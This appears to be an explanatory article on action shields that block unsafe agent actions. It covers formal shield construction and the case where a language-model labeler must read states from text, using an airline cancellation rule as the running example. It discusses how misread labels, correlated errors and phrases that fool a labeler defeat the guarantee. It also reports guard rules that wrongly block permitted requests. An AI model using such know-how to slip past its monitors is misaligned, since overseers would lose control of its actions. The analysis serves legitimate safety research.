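# Can per-state action shields work for agents whose states are described in natural language?

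## What an action shield is and where natural language enters

An action shield is software that checks each action an automated agent proposes and blocks it if a safety rule forbids it in the current situation. The idea comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves mathematically what a system can and cannot do. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Their shield intervenes only when an action could lead to a violation. They proved that, with the shield in place, the rule holds both during and after learning.

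The proof depends on an exact description of the situation. In the running example, a controller for a hot-water tank, that description consists of only the water level and the position of the inflow valve. An agent built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write text) has no such description. Its information comes from emails, web pages, the output of other programs and customer messages, so something has to turn text into facts before a rule can apply to them. It is unclear how much of the guarantee still holds after that step.

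### Agents, states and rules

Shielding borrows its vocabulary from reinforcement learning. An agent picks an action, the environment changes in response and returns an observation, and the agent's policy determines which action it picks given what it has observed. For a language agent, the policy is the model together with its instructions. (Customer-service work also uses "policy" for a company's written rules. "Rulebook" is the safer word for those.)

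An airline help desk will serve as a running example. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates one to test agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent books, changes and cancels flights in a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent does this through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as `cancel_reservation` with a reservation number. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) extends the benchmark and prints its airline rulebook. Under one rule, the agent must not cancel a trip if "any portion of the flight has already been flown" and has to transfer the customer to a human. According to the rulebook, the booking software does not check the cancellation rules, so the cancellation will go through even if the agent overlooks this one.

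The state is the set of facts about the agent and its environment that determine which actions are safe. Classical shielding models the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite list of states, a list of actions, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. In Yao and colleagues' help desk, the environment's state is the contents of the database, which the agent can learn about only through its tool calls. Barres and colleagues add a log of everything the parties have said and done so far, so part of the state is text.

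A safety specification formally states what must never happen, or what must happen before something else. A specification counts as one if every violation shows up after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the examples of a water tank whose level should never fall below one liter and a valve that, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. The airline clause also qualifies, because once the agent has cancelled a partly flown booking, nothing it does later can make that run compliant.

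### The shield as a map

At its simplest, a shield is a function from each state to the set of actions allowed there:

$$\text{allowed}\colon S \to 2^{A}$$

where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ the set of actions and $2^{A}$ the collection of all subsets of $A$. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses an equivalent form, a function that returns 1 for a safe pair of state and action and 0 for an unsafe one. Applying it to a policy that chooses at random is easy: set the probability of every unsafe action to zero and rescale the rest. Suppose that an airline agent, faced with a customer who has flown one leg, would cancel with probability 0.6, transfer the customer with probability 0.3 and ask another question with probability 0.1. The shield removes the cancellation, and the other two rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The paper adds a condition that will matter a good deal for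 language agents: the method assumes an accurate shield, because an inaccurate one can discard the best safe action.

Rules about order, such as "no booking before a distance check", depend on what the agent did earlier, so a map from the present state can enforce them only if the state records that history. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) starts from a more general object, a function from the whole history of states to a set of permitted actions. The two forms are equivalent if the state carries enough memory. The paper's example is a car one meter from a wall, which is safe when parked and lethal at high speed. The car's current position isn't enough to determine which actions are safe, but its last few positions are, because they determine its speed. Similarly, a per-state shield can enforce the booking rule if the state includes one bit recording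 whether the distance check is done, provided that something keeps that bit up to date.

A separate choice is whether the shield acts before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, and a post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen. Alshiekh and colleagues call these preemptive and post-posed shielding. Their post-shield replaces an unsafe action with a safe one, and if the agent submits a ranking of actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) shows how to convert either kind into the other. A pre-shield built from a post-shield offers exactly the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. A post-shield built from a pre-shield passes any choice on the pre-shield's list and replaces any other with a safe one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*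 (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that pre-shielding is hard to integrate unless the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, whereas a post-shield can overwrite the agent's output.

Tool-using agents allow both arrangements, in altered form, and *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that can use either. A language model writes a tool call fragment by fragment, drawing each fragment from a probability distribution. If the shield has access to that distribution, it sets to zero the probability of any fragment that could only continue into the name of a forbidden tool. This pre-shield constrains each argument separately, so a forbidden combination of arguments can still get through, and the shield must also check the finished call. Without access to the distribution, it can only check the finished call. A blocked call does not run.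 The agent instead receives the passage of the rulebook it violated and a suggested next call, and must decide how to proceed.

Neither arrangement restricts the agent's messages. Barres and colleagues count a message to the customer as an action, like a tool call, but the shield of Anand and colleagues acts only on tool calls. A shielded agent could still promise a refund that the airline does not owe.

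### Formulas and propositions

A program needs rules with exactly one meaning. A common choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about the order of events. Its building blocks are propositions, yes-or-no facts that are true or false at each step of a run. For the airline two are enough: *flown* (the customer has flown a segment of this booking) and *cancel* (the agent is cancelling it now). The usual connectives combine propositions, with $\neg$ for "not" and $\rightarrow$ for "if … then". Temporal operators place them in time. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step from here on", so the airline clause becomes

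$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{flown} \rightarrow \neg\,\textit{cancel})$$

or, in words: at every step, if the customer has flown a segment, the agent does not cancel. Anand and colleagues take their examples from a manual for booking business trips. The rule that a distance check must come before any booking is

$$\neg\,\textit{booked} \;\mathbf{W}\; \textit{checked}$$

where $\mathbf{W}$, "weak until", forbids bookings until the check occurs, and forever if it never does. Another of their rules bans flights on short routes:

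$$\mathbf{G}(\textit{short} \rightarrow \mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\textit{flight})$$

Once a check has returned a distance below 500 km, the agent may never book a flight on that route. The shield has to track each route separately so that a check of Toronto–Chicago doesn't allow a booking to Montreal. It also has to apply *flown* to the right reservation.

LTL can also state duties, with the operator $\mathbf{F}$ for "at some point". *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) gives the example of a valid invoice that the agent must eventually pay. Payment months later still complies, so no finite stretch of behavior breaks the rule. Their monitor therefore returns "satisfied", "violated" or "neither yet". Anand and colleagues make such duties enforceable with a deadline. The agent ends a task by calling `done`, and the shield blocks that call while a duty remains open (up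 to a preset limit on the number of calls).

None of these formulas helps anyone find out whether *flown* is true. In the water tank a sensor supplies the answer. For text, Alamdari and colleagues define a labeling function

$$L\colon (I \times O)^{+} \to 2^{P}$$

which takes the whole sequence of inputs and outputs so far and returns the set of propositions that now hold. A labeler is the component that computes this function. It is often a language model, though the definition also covers a trained classifier, a unit test or a human. It needs the whole sequence because any single message may reveal only part of what matters.

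*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on autonomous systems, defines both pre-shields and post-shields over sequences of observations and actions, without mentioning a known state. The definitions therefore apply whether the observations are sensor readings or emails. With emails, someone still has to compute the shield's output, and the natural way is to translate the text into propositions and then use those to reach a verdict. Alamdari and colleagues prove that their monitor is sound if the labeler is perfect.

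### The same fact in a record and in a message

If the airline's database had a field called `has_flown_segment`, labeling would only require looking it up. The rulebook that Barres and colleagues print lists no such field. A reservation holds its flights, passengers, payment methods, creation time, bags and insurance, so the agent has to infer whether a segment has been flown. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) gives an example of this reasoning. The current time is May 15, 2024, and the record lists a flight on May 12, so the check for flown segments fails and the agent must deny the cancellation. An ordinary program could compare the dates just as well, but the comparison already involves an interpretation, because a past date shows that the plane was due to leave but not whether the customer was on it.

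Now suppose a customer writes, "I took the outbound flight but missed the return." The fact is the same, but a labeler needs several steps to extract it. It has to check that the outbound flight belongs to the booking the customer wants to cancel, and it has to count "took" as flown. It also must not let the second half of the sentence override the first, as a program that searched for the word "missed" would. Another customer might write "we got as far as Denver" or "there's only the trip home left", and neither contains any form of the verb "fly". A customer who wants a refund also has a motive to write "I never boarded" even if it is false, and a labeler that turns this into *not flown* treats an unverified claim as a fact.

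For this clause, a cautious builder could ignore the conversation and rely on dates. Other clauses in the same rulebook depend on information that exists only in the conversation. A customer with travel insurance may cancel for health or weather reasons, and the agent has to ask for the reason. The agent must also get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking.

### Three designs

The most conservative design is a symbolic shield, a deterministic program that applies explicit rules, which reads only structured tool calls and their structured results. The agent looks up the reservation, the shield stores the flight dates, and when the agent proposes `cancel_reservation`, the shield compares them with today's date. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) comes close to this design. One of its compiled rules blocks `cancel_reservation` while the predicate `has_flown_segment` holds. The shield takes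 facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent can't change the verdict by asserting "the customer has not flown yet". Yu and colleagues acknowledge that tools which return only free text would weaken the scheme. Free text in user messages already caused an error in one travel task, where a fixed program looked for verbs that signal a request, recognized none in "add an event", and refused a legitimate call.

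A second design puts a labeler in front of the symbolic shield. A language model reads "I took the outbound flight but missed the return" and outputs *flown* for that reservation. Everything after that is deterministic, and the cancellation fails for the same reason as before. Anand and colleagues use this design. For each tool output in natural language, the specification lists a few possible labels, and the labeler picks one of them or none. It also converts the opening request into a structured record with named fields, such as origin, destination, travel class and whether the trip is urgent. The narrow format is probably deliberate, because it limits the model to small questions with checkable answers.

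The remaining design is a guard model, a language model that reads the rulebook, the conversation and the proposed call and decides whether the call is safe. It needs no propositions or formulas, so it can pick up on a hint that nobody thought to name in advance, such as a complaint about the meal on the outbound trip. However, nobody can prove anything about its verdict. For this reason, *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025), a vision paper with no experiments, argues that language models may help to draft rules and anticipate events, but that the construction and enforcement of monitors "must remain formal". A guard model can still be right more often than a provably correct program that works from bad labels, but only measurement can show whether it is.

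### Where a model's reading can fail

Before deployment, someone has to translate the rulebook into formulas. When a language model does this, the process is called autoformalization, and the model can misread the rules. The airline clause is only one sentence long, but formalizing it requires several decisions: whether *flown* becomes true at takeoff or at landing (the flight records have a status "flying" for planes in the air), whether a customer who never showed up counts as having flown, and what should happen when the shield has no information. On the last point, Yu and colleagues distinguish a prohibition, which blocks a call while some fact holds, from a precondition, which blocks it until some fact holds. If the fact is missing, a prohibition allows the call and a precondition blocks it. Their rule on flown segments is a prohibition.

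Translation can also produce rules that look correct but are wrong. The rulebook forbids changes to basic-economy flights, and Yu and colleagues' compiler attached that ban to the tool that updates a reservation's flights. Cabin changes use the same tool, so the ban also blocks them, even though the rulebook allows them for basic economy.

The other point of failure is the state, which a model can misread at run time. For example, the labeler may miss that the customer has already flown, or assign the flight to the wrong reservation. The symbolic shield then applies its rules correctly to false facts, and its verdict can be wrong.

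Errors in translating a rule into a formula and errors in reading the state call for different remedies. People can inspect and test a formula before relying on it, but a mistake they miss will recur in every conversation that involves the rule. The shield reads the state anew at each step, from text that no one has checked and that may come partly from a person who wants the shield to misread it. A guard model interprets the rule and the state in one pass, so when it errs, there is no formula or list of propositions to show which interpretation was wrong. Hand-written rules over database fields avoid both kinds of model error, though Anand and colleagues note that the translation is laborious and difficult even for experts.

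### What scale would mean

In classical shielding, scale mostly means the number of states. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle environments with billions of states. That figure is of little use for judging whether shielding works for language agents, because the hard part comes before computing the shield.

One demand is more varied text, such as rambling customer messages, forwarded email threads and web pages in any format. Another is more rules. Yu and colleagues compiled the airline rulebook into ten rules, using predicates from a set of 34 that people had prepared for three customer-service domains. A hospital or a bank would need far more rules, and each new one may add propositions that the labeler has to recognize. Tasks also get longer, which means more readings and larger gaps between the events that a rule connects. In controlled experiments, Alamdari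 and colleagues found that language models working alone judged such rules markedly less accurately as the distance between events, the number of rules or the number of propositions grew.

A shield's guarantee must still be useful when states are described in natural language. Könighofer and colleagues stress that even a classical shield guarantees safety only relative to its model of the world, so it offers no protection against dangers the model leaves out. A labeler adds another condition. For a well-built shield, the guarantee becomes "the agent never cancels a flown booking, provided that the labeler reads every message correctly." An operator can do little with that guarantee without knowing how often the labeler fails over a task of realistic length, including on hostile messages. The operator also needs to know what the shield still allows the agent to do, since a shield that blocks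 every cancellation would also satisfy the airline's rule.

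## How a shield is computed when the state is known

Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield before the agent acts. They compute it from the safety specification and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. The calculation doesn't use the agent's goals or inner workings, so one shield can serve many agents.

A shield has to do more than compare each proposed action with the rule, because some actions break no rule themselves but leave the agent with no sure way to avoid breaking one later. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before anything abnormal happens. Their construction finds such actions by working backward from the violations.

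### From a rule to a list of allowed actions

In the airline benchmark a cancellation takes effect at once, so there is little to foresee. Suppose the airline adds a tool, `queue`, which puts a booking on a list. A program cancels everything on the list overnight. Until then the booking is locked, and nobody can cancel it by hand or take it off the list. The rule is still that no cancellation may take effect once the customer has flown a segment.

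The construction first turns the rule into a safety automaton, a machine that reads a run step by step and moves between a fixed number of internal states, one of which is an error state. Known algorithms do this for any safety rule written in LTL. The airline clause needs only two states, "no violation so far" and "violation". The automaton moves to "violation" when a cancellation takes effect on a flown booking, and stays there.

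The abstraction is another automaton, which lists what can happen but gives no probabilities. In this example, after each of the agent's actions, the customer may board, the overnight program may run, or nothing may happen. Once a segment is flown, it stays flown. The table shows where each action can lead. "Wait" stands for any action that doesn't change the booking, such as sending the customer a message.

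| State of the booking | `cancel` | `queue` | wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unflown | Cancelled | Queued, Flown and queued, or Cancelled | Unflown or Flown |
| Flown | Violation | Flown and queued, or Violation | Flown |
| Queued | locked | locked | Queued, Flown and queued, or Cancelled |
| Flown and queued | locked | locked | Flown and queued, or Violation |
| Cancelled | no effect | no effect | Cancelled |

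Pairing the states of the two automata gives the positions of a game between the agent, which picks actions, and the environment, which picks any response that the abstraction permits. The agent wins if the run never reaches a violation. Treating customers as opponents covers the worst case, even though they aren't really opponents. This game has six positions, the five in the table and Violation, while the water tank's game has 602.

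Solving the game means deleting every state from which the environment could force a violation. Violation itself is deleted first, then "Flown and queued", because the agent can only wait there and the overnight program may then cancel a flown booking. "Queued" is deleted next because, although the customer may never board, the agent can no longer rule out a violation. The search then stops, since each remaining state has at least one action that can't lead to a deleted state. These states (Unflown, Flown and Cancelled) form the winning region, $W$.

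The shield follows directly. If $\text{next}(s,a)$ is the set of states that action $a$ can lead to from state $s$, then

$$\text{allowed}(s) = \{\, a \in A : \text{next}(s,a) \subseteq W \,\}$$

The shield allows an agent to cancel or wait if the booking is unflown, but only to wait if it has been flown. It blocks `queue` in both cases. A checker that looked only for the immediate cancellation of a flown booking would have allowed `queue`.

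The water tank's shield uses the same kind of lookahead. The tank's valve must hold each new position for at least three seconds. While it is open, up to two liters flow in each second, and possibly nothing flows out. Opening the valve at 94 liters could therefore bring the tank to 100, which the rule forbids, so the shield prevents opening it above 93.

### What the theorem guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties, correctness and minimal interference. Correctness means that no run breaks the specification, whatever the agent proposes, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. Correctness holds because every state in the winning region has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the region. An agent that starts in the region and takes only allowed actions therefore never leaves it.

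Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only when it must. For example, it must block `queue` on an unflown booking, because some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything the shield has observed so far gives the customer a positive chance of boarding before the overnight run. In that environment, no later choice by the agent could rule out a violation, so a shield that allowed `queue` would not be safe in every environment the abstraction describes. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, state the related fact that if a safety rule is enforceable, there is a unique most permissive way to enforce it, which contains all the others. Once the rule and the abstraction are fixed, the designer has no further trade-off to make between safety and freedom.

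The guarantee holds only if the agent starts inside the winning region. If a colleague queued the booking yesterday, the agent inherits a state that no shield can make safe. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024) note in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* that for some rules the winning region is empty, so no shield exists.

The guarantee, however, depends mostly on the abstraction, which must include everything the real environment can do. Including events that never happen is safe, but the shield may then block actions unnecessarily. If the abstraction leaves out something the environment can do, the guarantee no longer holds, because the construction counts any run in which the environment departs from the abstraction as a win for the agent. Such a run enters what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", from which no action can lose the game, so the shield blocks nothing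 from then on. For example, if the airline's operations center began to queue cancellations itself, and the abstraction contained no such event, the shield would stop protecting a booking as soon as the center queued its cancellation.

### Safety and learning speed

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated domains: a robot in two small grid worlds, a car driving around a block, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The shields for the grid worlds, the car and the tank each took two seconds or less to compute. In the grid worlds, only the unshielded robots received the negative rewards that mark a violation. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

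Shielded agents also tended to learn faster in three of the domains, and about as fast as unshielded ones in *Seaquest*. The faster learning is partly because an agent can also learn from blocked actions. When the robot submitted a ranking of three actions, it could update its estimates for up to four actions after a single move. But in the larger grid world, only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best path. These experiments show what a shield can do with a good abstraction, but they give little evidence about how hard it is to obtain one, since the grid worlds came with exact models.

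### Allowing a small chance of harm

A classical shield blocks any action that could lead to an unavoidable violation, however improbable. In many environments this leaves the agent with little to do, or with nothing. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore attach probabilities to the environment's moves. For each action $a$ in state $s$ they compute $v_s(a)$, the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes $a$ and then always makes the safest choice. Their shield allows the actions

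$$\{\, a : \delta \cdot v_s(a) \le \min_{a'} v_s(a') \,\}$$

where $\delta$ is a number from 0 to 1 that the designer sets. At $\delta = 0.5$ an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. At $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and at $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. A fixed cap of, say, 1 percent could leave no action at all in a state where every option carries a risk of 2 percent, while the relative threshold always leaves the safest. It has an odd consequence for a help desk. Where some action carries no risk, twice that risk is still zero, so for any $\delta$ above zero the shield blocks every risky action, just as a classical shield would. An agent that can usually send a harmless message would gain little from this kind of leniency.

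Limiting the risk of each decision also doesn't limit the total risk. An example in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* ends in an unavoidable step with a 10 percent risk of harm. Two earlier decisions each include an option that adds a separate 10 percent risk. If the overall limit is 20 percent, the agent can take one of these options, for a total risk of 19 percent, but not both, for 27.1 percent. At $\delta = 0.5$ the shield allows both, because each is less than twice as risky as its alternative. To allow one but not both, a shield would have to account for whether the agent had already taken the first risky option.

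The paper proves that, even with a record of the past, for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 there are environments in which no shield can both keep every agent within the limit and leave every acceptable agent alone. Suppose that chance sends an agent left or right with equal probability, each side offers one harmless and one fatal action, and the limit is 50 percent. An agent that would choose the fatal action on only one side is within the limit, but one that would choose it on both sides is certain to do harm. When a run goes left and the agent picks the fatal action, the shield can't observe what the agent would have done on the right, so it must either block an acceptable agent or risk passing an unacceptable one.

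The paper describes several compromises. A pessimistic shield is computed by assuming the worst about the paths not taken. It keeps the total under the limit, but in the experiments it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. An optimistic shield is computed by assuming the best. In the experiments it blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but its guarantee is weaker. Another design starts with a conservative shield and uses logs of past behavior to permit more actions, rechecking the overall risk after each addition. It stays safe and becomes more permissive over time, but it may need large logs.

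### How states multiply

Each yes-or-no proposition doubles the number of possible combinations, so $n$ propositions give up to $2^n$ states. Ten propositions give up to 1,024, and twenty give up to 1,048,576. Yu and colleagues' 34 predicates would give up to about 17 billion, and the memory that rules about order require would add more. The true number is usually smaller because some combinations never occur. In the example above, *flown*, *queued* and *cancelled* have eight combinations, but cancelling a booking takes it off the list, which leaves six.

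Designers can also drop facts that don't matter for safety. Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. Since each dot is either present or eaten, a full model of their maze has about $10^{50}$ states. The dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and dropping them leaves about $10^{12}$ states. That was still too many to handle at once, so they computed the shield state by state and ghost by ghost, which took about six hours on a single processor for the largest maze. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a current software tool for building shields that starts with the same pruning and requires the user to supply the safety property and the risk threshold.

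Splitting a problem into parts makes a shield easier to compute when the parts don't interact. Ten bookings with six states each have about 60 million joint states, but if no rule links one booking to another, ten separate six-state shields are enough. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reports similar savings for agents that can observe only part of their state.

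If $m$ rules can switch on and off while the agent runs, preparing a shield for every subset of rules means computing up to $2^m$ shields. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield per rule and combine the relevant ones at run time by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave a state with no allowed action, for example when one rule forbids everything except waiting and another forbids waiting. The method then deletes such states and repeats the backward search. In their robot-navigation tests, combining shields took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, while computing a new shield from scratch took up to five times as long.

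The game can be made finite even when a refund can take infinitely many values. Rodríguez and colleagues do this by replacing each comparison in a rule, such as "the refund is at most the price paid", with a proposition, and adding a formula for which combinations of comparisons can be true together.

### Computing only the near future

A shield needs verdicts only for states the agent visits. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) computes verdicts during the run, and only for states the agent could reach soon. The test case is a two-player version of the game *Snake*, in which a snake chooses its direction only at crossings. While the snake travels along a corridor, the shield computes the risk of each option at the next crossing, allowing for every move the other snake might make in the meantime.

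Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the worst case. But the time grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Könighofer and colleagues give no upper bound on it. The agent therefore needs a harmless way to wait, which a help-desk agent would normally have. A simple learning agent won 96 of 100 games with the shield in place, while an agent trained and run without one won 54.

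The same experiments show that the shield has to stay on after training. The researchers trained four versions of a more aggressive agent and ran each for 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. Without a shield in these games, the version trained without one won 870 and the version trained with an ordinary shield won 698. An agent that has never experienced the consequences of an unsafe action has little reason to avoid it. Penalizing blocked actions during training raised the number of wins only to 741 or 776, depending on the threshold. With a shield in place, all four versions won between 906 and 925 games.

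A shield's guarantee covers only the steps it looks ahead. Jansen and colleagues, who looked ten steps ahead in *Pac-Man*, defend this limit by arguing that the probability of a violation over an unlimited future is often one, and that errors in a learned model add up. But their shield helped less in larger mazes with more ghosts. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent. With three ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose from 1 to 7 percent, and with four ghosts in the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without the shield. Several ghosts can slowly encircle the player, and by the time capture is less than ten steps away, there may be no escape.

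Shielding only some of the decisions also saves effort. In a simulated warehouse, Jansen and colleagues shielded only the crossings nearest the exit, where forklifts crowd together. Shielding two crossings raised the success rate from 16 to 31 percent, and shielding eight raised it to 71 percent. Shielding more than eight added very little. An airline could check only the calls that change a booking, provided nothing else the agent does can lead to harm.

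### Rules about the past and the distant future

A per-state shield needs memory to enforce rules about order, and the automaton supplies it. The automaton for "look up the booking before cancelling it" has three states: not yet looked up, looked up, and violation. The product pairs these with the states of the booking, so "Unflown" becomes two states, one before the look-up and one after it. The shield allows `cancel` only in the second.

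Rules that count steps work the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues forbid the grid-world robot from staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, and the automaton for that rule counts the steps. Tracking this history enlarges the state space. A rule with a limit of 100 steps needs roughly 100 memory states, and a look-up rule for ten bookings needs a separate bit for each booking.

Duties without a deadline, such as the invoice that an agent must eventually pay, are harder to enforce. A shield that judges single actions would have to let the agent wait one more day, every day, so the agent might never pay. A shield could impose a deadline of ten days, but a deadline of eleven days would be more permissive and still correct, and any deadline could be extended in the same way. Corsi and colleagues point out that rules of this kind therefore have no unique most permissive controller.

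A shield can block harm that accumulates in small amounts if the state includes the running total. For example, if an airline limits goodwill payments to $300 per customer, a shield that tracks the total would block a fourth payment of $100, which a check of each payment on its own would allow. But if the record is lost when the conversation ends, the shield will miss payments made in earlier conversations. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Does Not Compose* that safeguards which reset after each run miss harm spread over several runs. They calculate that a safeguard which works 95 percent of the time is more likely than not to fail within fourteen runs if its failures are independent.

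### What a text environment lacks

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs some model of which actions are unsafe, and when. They argue that any method needs one if the safe actions depend on the state. In their *Seaquest* experiment, the agent received only images of the screen, but the shield read the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board directly from the game's simulator. A shield for an agent that handles customer emails has no simulator from which to read *flown*.

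To compute a shield for a text environment, a designer first has to choose the set of states. If the designer lists *flown* and *queued* but forgets that an airline may already have rebooked a passenger, the shield will treat the situations before and after rebooking as the same state. Classical shields can have this problem too, but someone designing a shield for a water tank has far fewer facts to consider.

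It is also unclear what the abstraction should contain. Anand and colleagues build their game from a written manual, but no manual lists what a customer may do or write next. A cautious designer could allow for nearly any event, including bookings that enter the overnight queue by themselves. In the airline example, the backward search would then delete Flown as well as the two queued states. The only action left for an unflown booking would be to cancel it at once, and a flown booking would have no safe action. A narrower abstraction allows the agent more actions, but the proof then covers only conversations that stay within that abstraction.

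The list of actions is also open-ended. An agent has a fixed set of tools, and some of their arguments come from a finite list, such as the benchmark's 2,000 reservation numbers, but other arguments and all messages to customers are free text. A message can change what happens next, for instance by assuring a customer that boarding the first flight won't affect a refund. To include messages in the game, a designer would have to define a few kinds of message, such as "asks for a reason" or "promises a refund", and something would have to read each message and classify it.

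## What misread states do to the guarantee

The monitor that Alamdari and colleagues built is sound only if its labeler is perfect, meaning that it never outputs a false proposition and never omits a relevant true one. A verdict of "violated" then means that nothing the agent does later could make the run comply, and "satisfied" means that nothing it does later could break the rule. Even with perfect labels, the monitor sometimes returns "neither yet" when the outcome is already settled, although Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that real specifications seldom produce such cases.

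Other formal systems make the same assumption in different ways. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail for tool-using agents, comes with a proof that its rule-evaluation program returns "true" exactly when the history satisfies the formula, for every formula, every history and every interpretation of the propositions. That includes wrong interpretations, so the proof would still hold if a labeler got *flown* wrong every time. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing the safety of agents in simulated physical environments, takes its labels directly from the simulator and uses only propositions that simulators can faithfully support.

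### What one wrong label does

A labeler can err in two ways on the airline clause. In a missed hazard, the customer has flown but the labeler outputs *unflown*, so the shield allows the cancellation and the safety guarantee fails. In a false alarm, the customer hasn't flown but the labeler outputs *flown*, so the shield blocks a legitimate request, which violates minimal interference. False alarms are usually less harmful because a human can still make the cancellation.

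When a labeler is in doubt, the cautious answer depends on the rule. For *flown*, it is "yes", because a wrong "yes" causes only a false alarm. But the airline's agent also needs the customer's explicit agreement before it changes a booking, and a wrong "yes" about that agreement is a missed hazard. If the airline also paid delay vouchers only to customers who had flown, neither answer for *flown* would be cautious under both rules that use it.

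Some errors also last longer than others. The monitor of Alamdari and colleagues uses progression, which rewrites the rule after each step into whatever must still hold. The rule $\mathbf{G}(\textit{flown} \rightarrow \neg\,\textit{cancel})$ stays the same after each step, so a misreading does harm only if it coincides with a proposed cancellation. But the rule that a distance check must precede any booking becomes "true" once the check has happened, because nothing remains to enforce. If the labeler mistakes "I'll check the distance" for a completed check, the monitor drops the rule for the rest of the run.

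The same researchers also built a version that restarts a rule after each verdict, partly because labelers are imprecise. With this version, one false verdict no longer ends the monitoring. But restarting could cause a new problem for the distance rule. If *checked* is true only at the moment of the check, the restarted rule would require another check before the next booking.

Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, develop a logic for working out which rules are immune to which faults in a monitor's input. They consider four faults, in which steps repeat, disappear, arrive out of order or change their content. In the help desk example, repeating a step or swapping two steps can't change whether the airline clause holds, because the clause tests each step separately. Swapping steps can change the verdict on the distance rule, since a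 booking may then appear to follow a check that it preceded. Neither rule is immune to lost steps or to altered steps, which include misread messages.

### How errors add up

Suppose that the labeler misses 1 percent of hazards and that the agent proposes 50 cancellations that the rule forbids. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$$

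or about 39.5 percent. At a miss rate of 0.1 percent it is about 4.9 percent. To keep it below 1 percent, the labeler could miss no more than about one hazard in 5,000.

The 50 are hazardous proposals, not steps, so a careful agent might take thousands of conversations to make that many, while an agent that retries every blocked call would get there much sooner. False alarms add up in the same way. A task with 50 legitimate calls and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent has a 39.5 percent chance of at least one wrongful block, again assuming independence.

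Independent errors are a poor assumption for language models. The same model reads every message under the same instructions, so if it misreads "we got as far as Denver" once, it will probably misread it again. This is an inference from how labelers work, and the numbers below are illustrative.

A labeler might miss half of all hazards in 2 percent of conversations, perhaps those with an unusual idiom, and none in the rest. Its average miss rate would still be 1 percent. In a conversation with 50 hazardous proposals, the chance of at least one miss would be only about 2 percent, but a conversation with any misses would have about 25, compared with the one or two typical of independent errors. Clustering leaves the expected number of misses unchanged but concentrates them in fewer conversations. If we know only that each decision has a 1 percent miss rate, the chance of at least one miss in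 50 could be anywhere from 1 to 50 percent.

Correlated errors make the simple calculation too pessimistic for a single long conversation but too optimistic for layered defenses. Suppose an agent misreads 2 percent of flown bookings as unflown and tries to cancel them, and the labeler misreads 1 percent. If their errors are independent, 0.02 percent of flown bookings get cancelled. If the labeler's errors all fall on messages the agent also misreads, 1 percent get cancelled, 50 times as many. Some overlap is likely, especially if the agent and the labeler are the same model, because an agent that tries to follow the rules will propose a forbidden cancellation mainly when the text is confusing. A miss rate measured on ordinary messages would then understate the miss rate on the messages where the shield is needed.

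Correlation also helps an attacker. A customer who finds a phrase that fools the labeler can use it again, or tell others about it.

### Allowing only what is safe in every possible state

Robots had this problem before language agents did, because a robot has to infer its position from camera images, much as a language agent has to infer from emails whether a customer has flown. One response is to track every state the system could be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them.

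*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds such a shield. The paper models the environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that depend on the state but doesn't see the state itself. After each action and observation, the shield computes the set of states that are still possible. It then applies the classical construction to these sets, allowing an action only if the agent would still have a safe strategy from every set the action could lead to.

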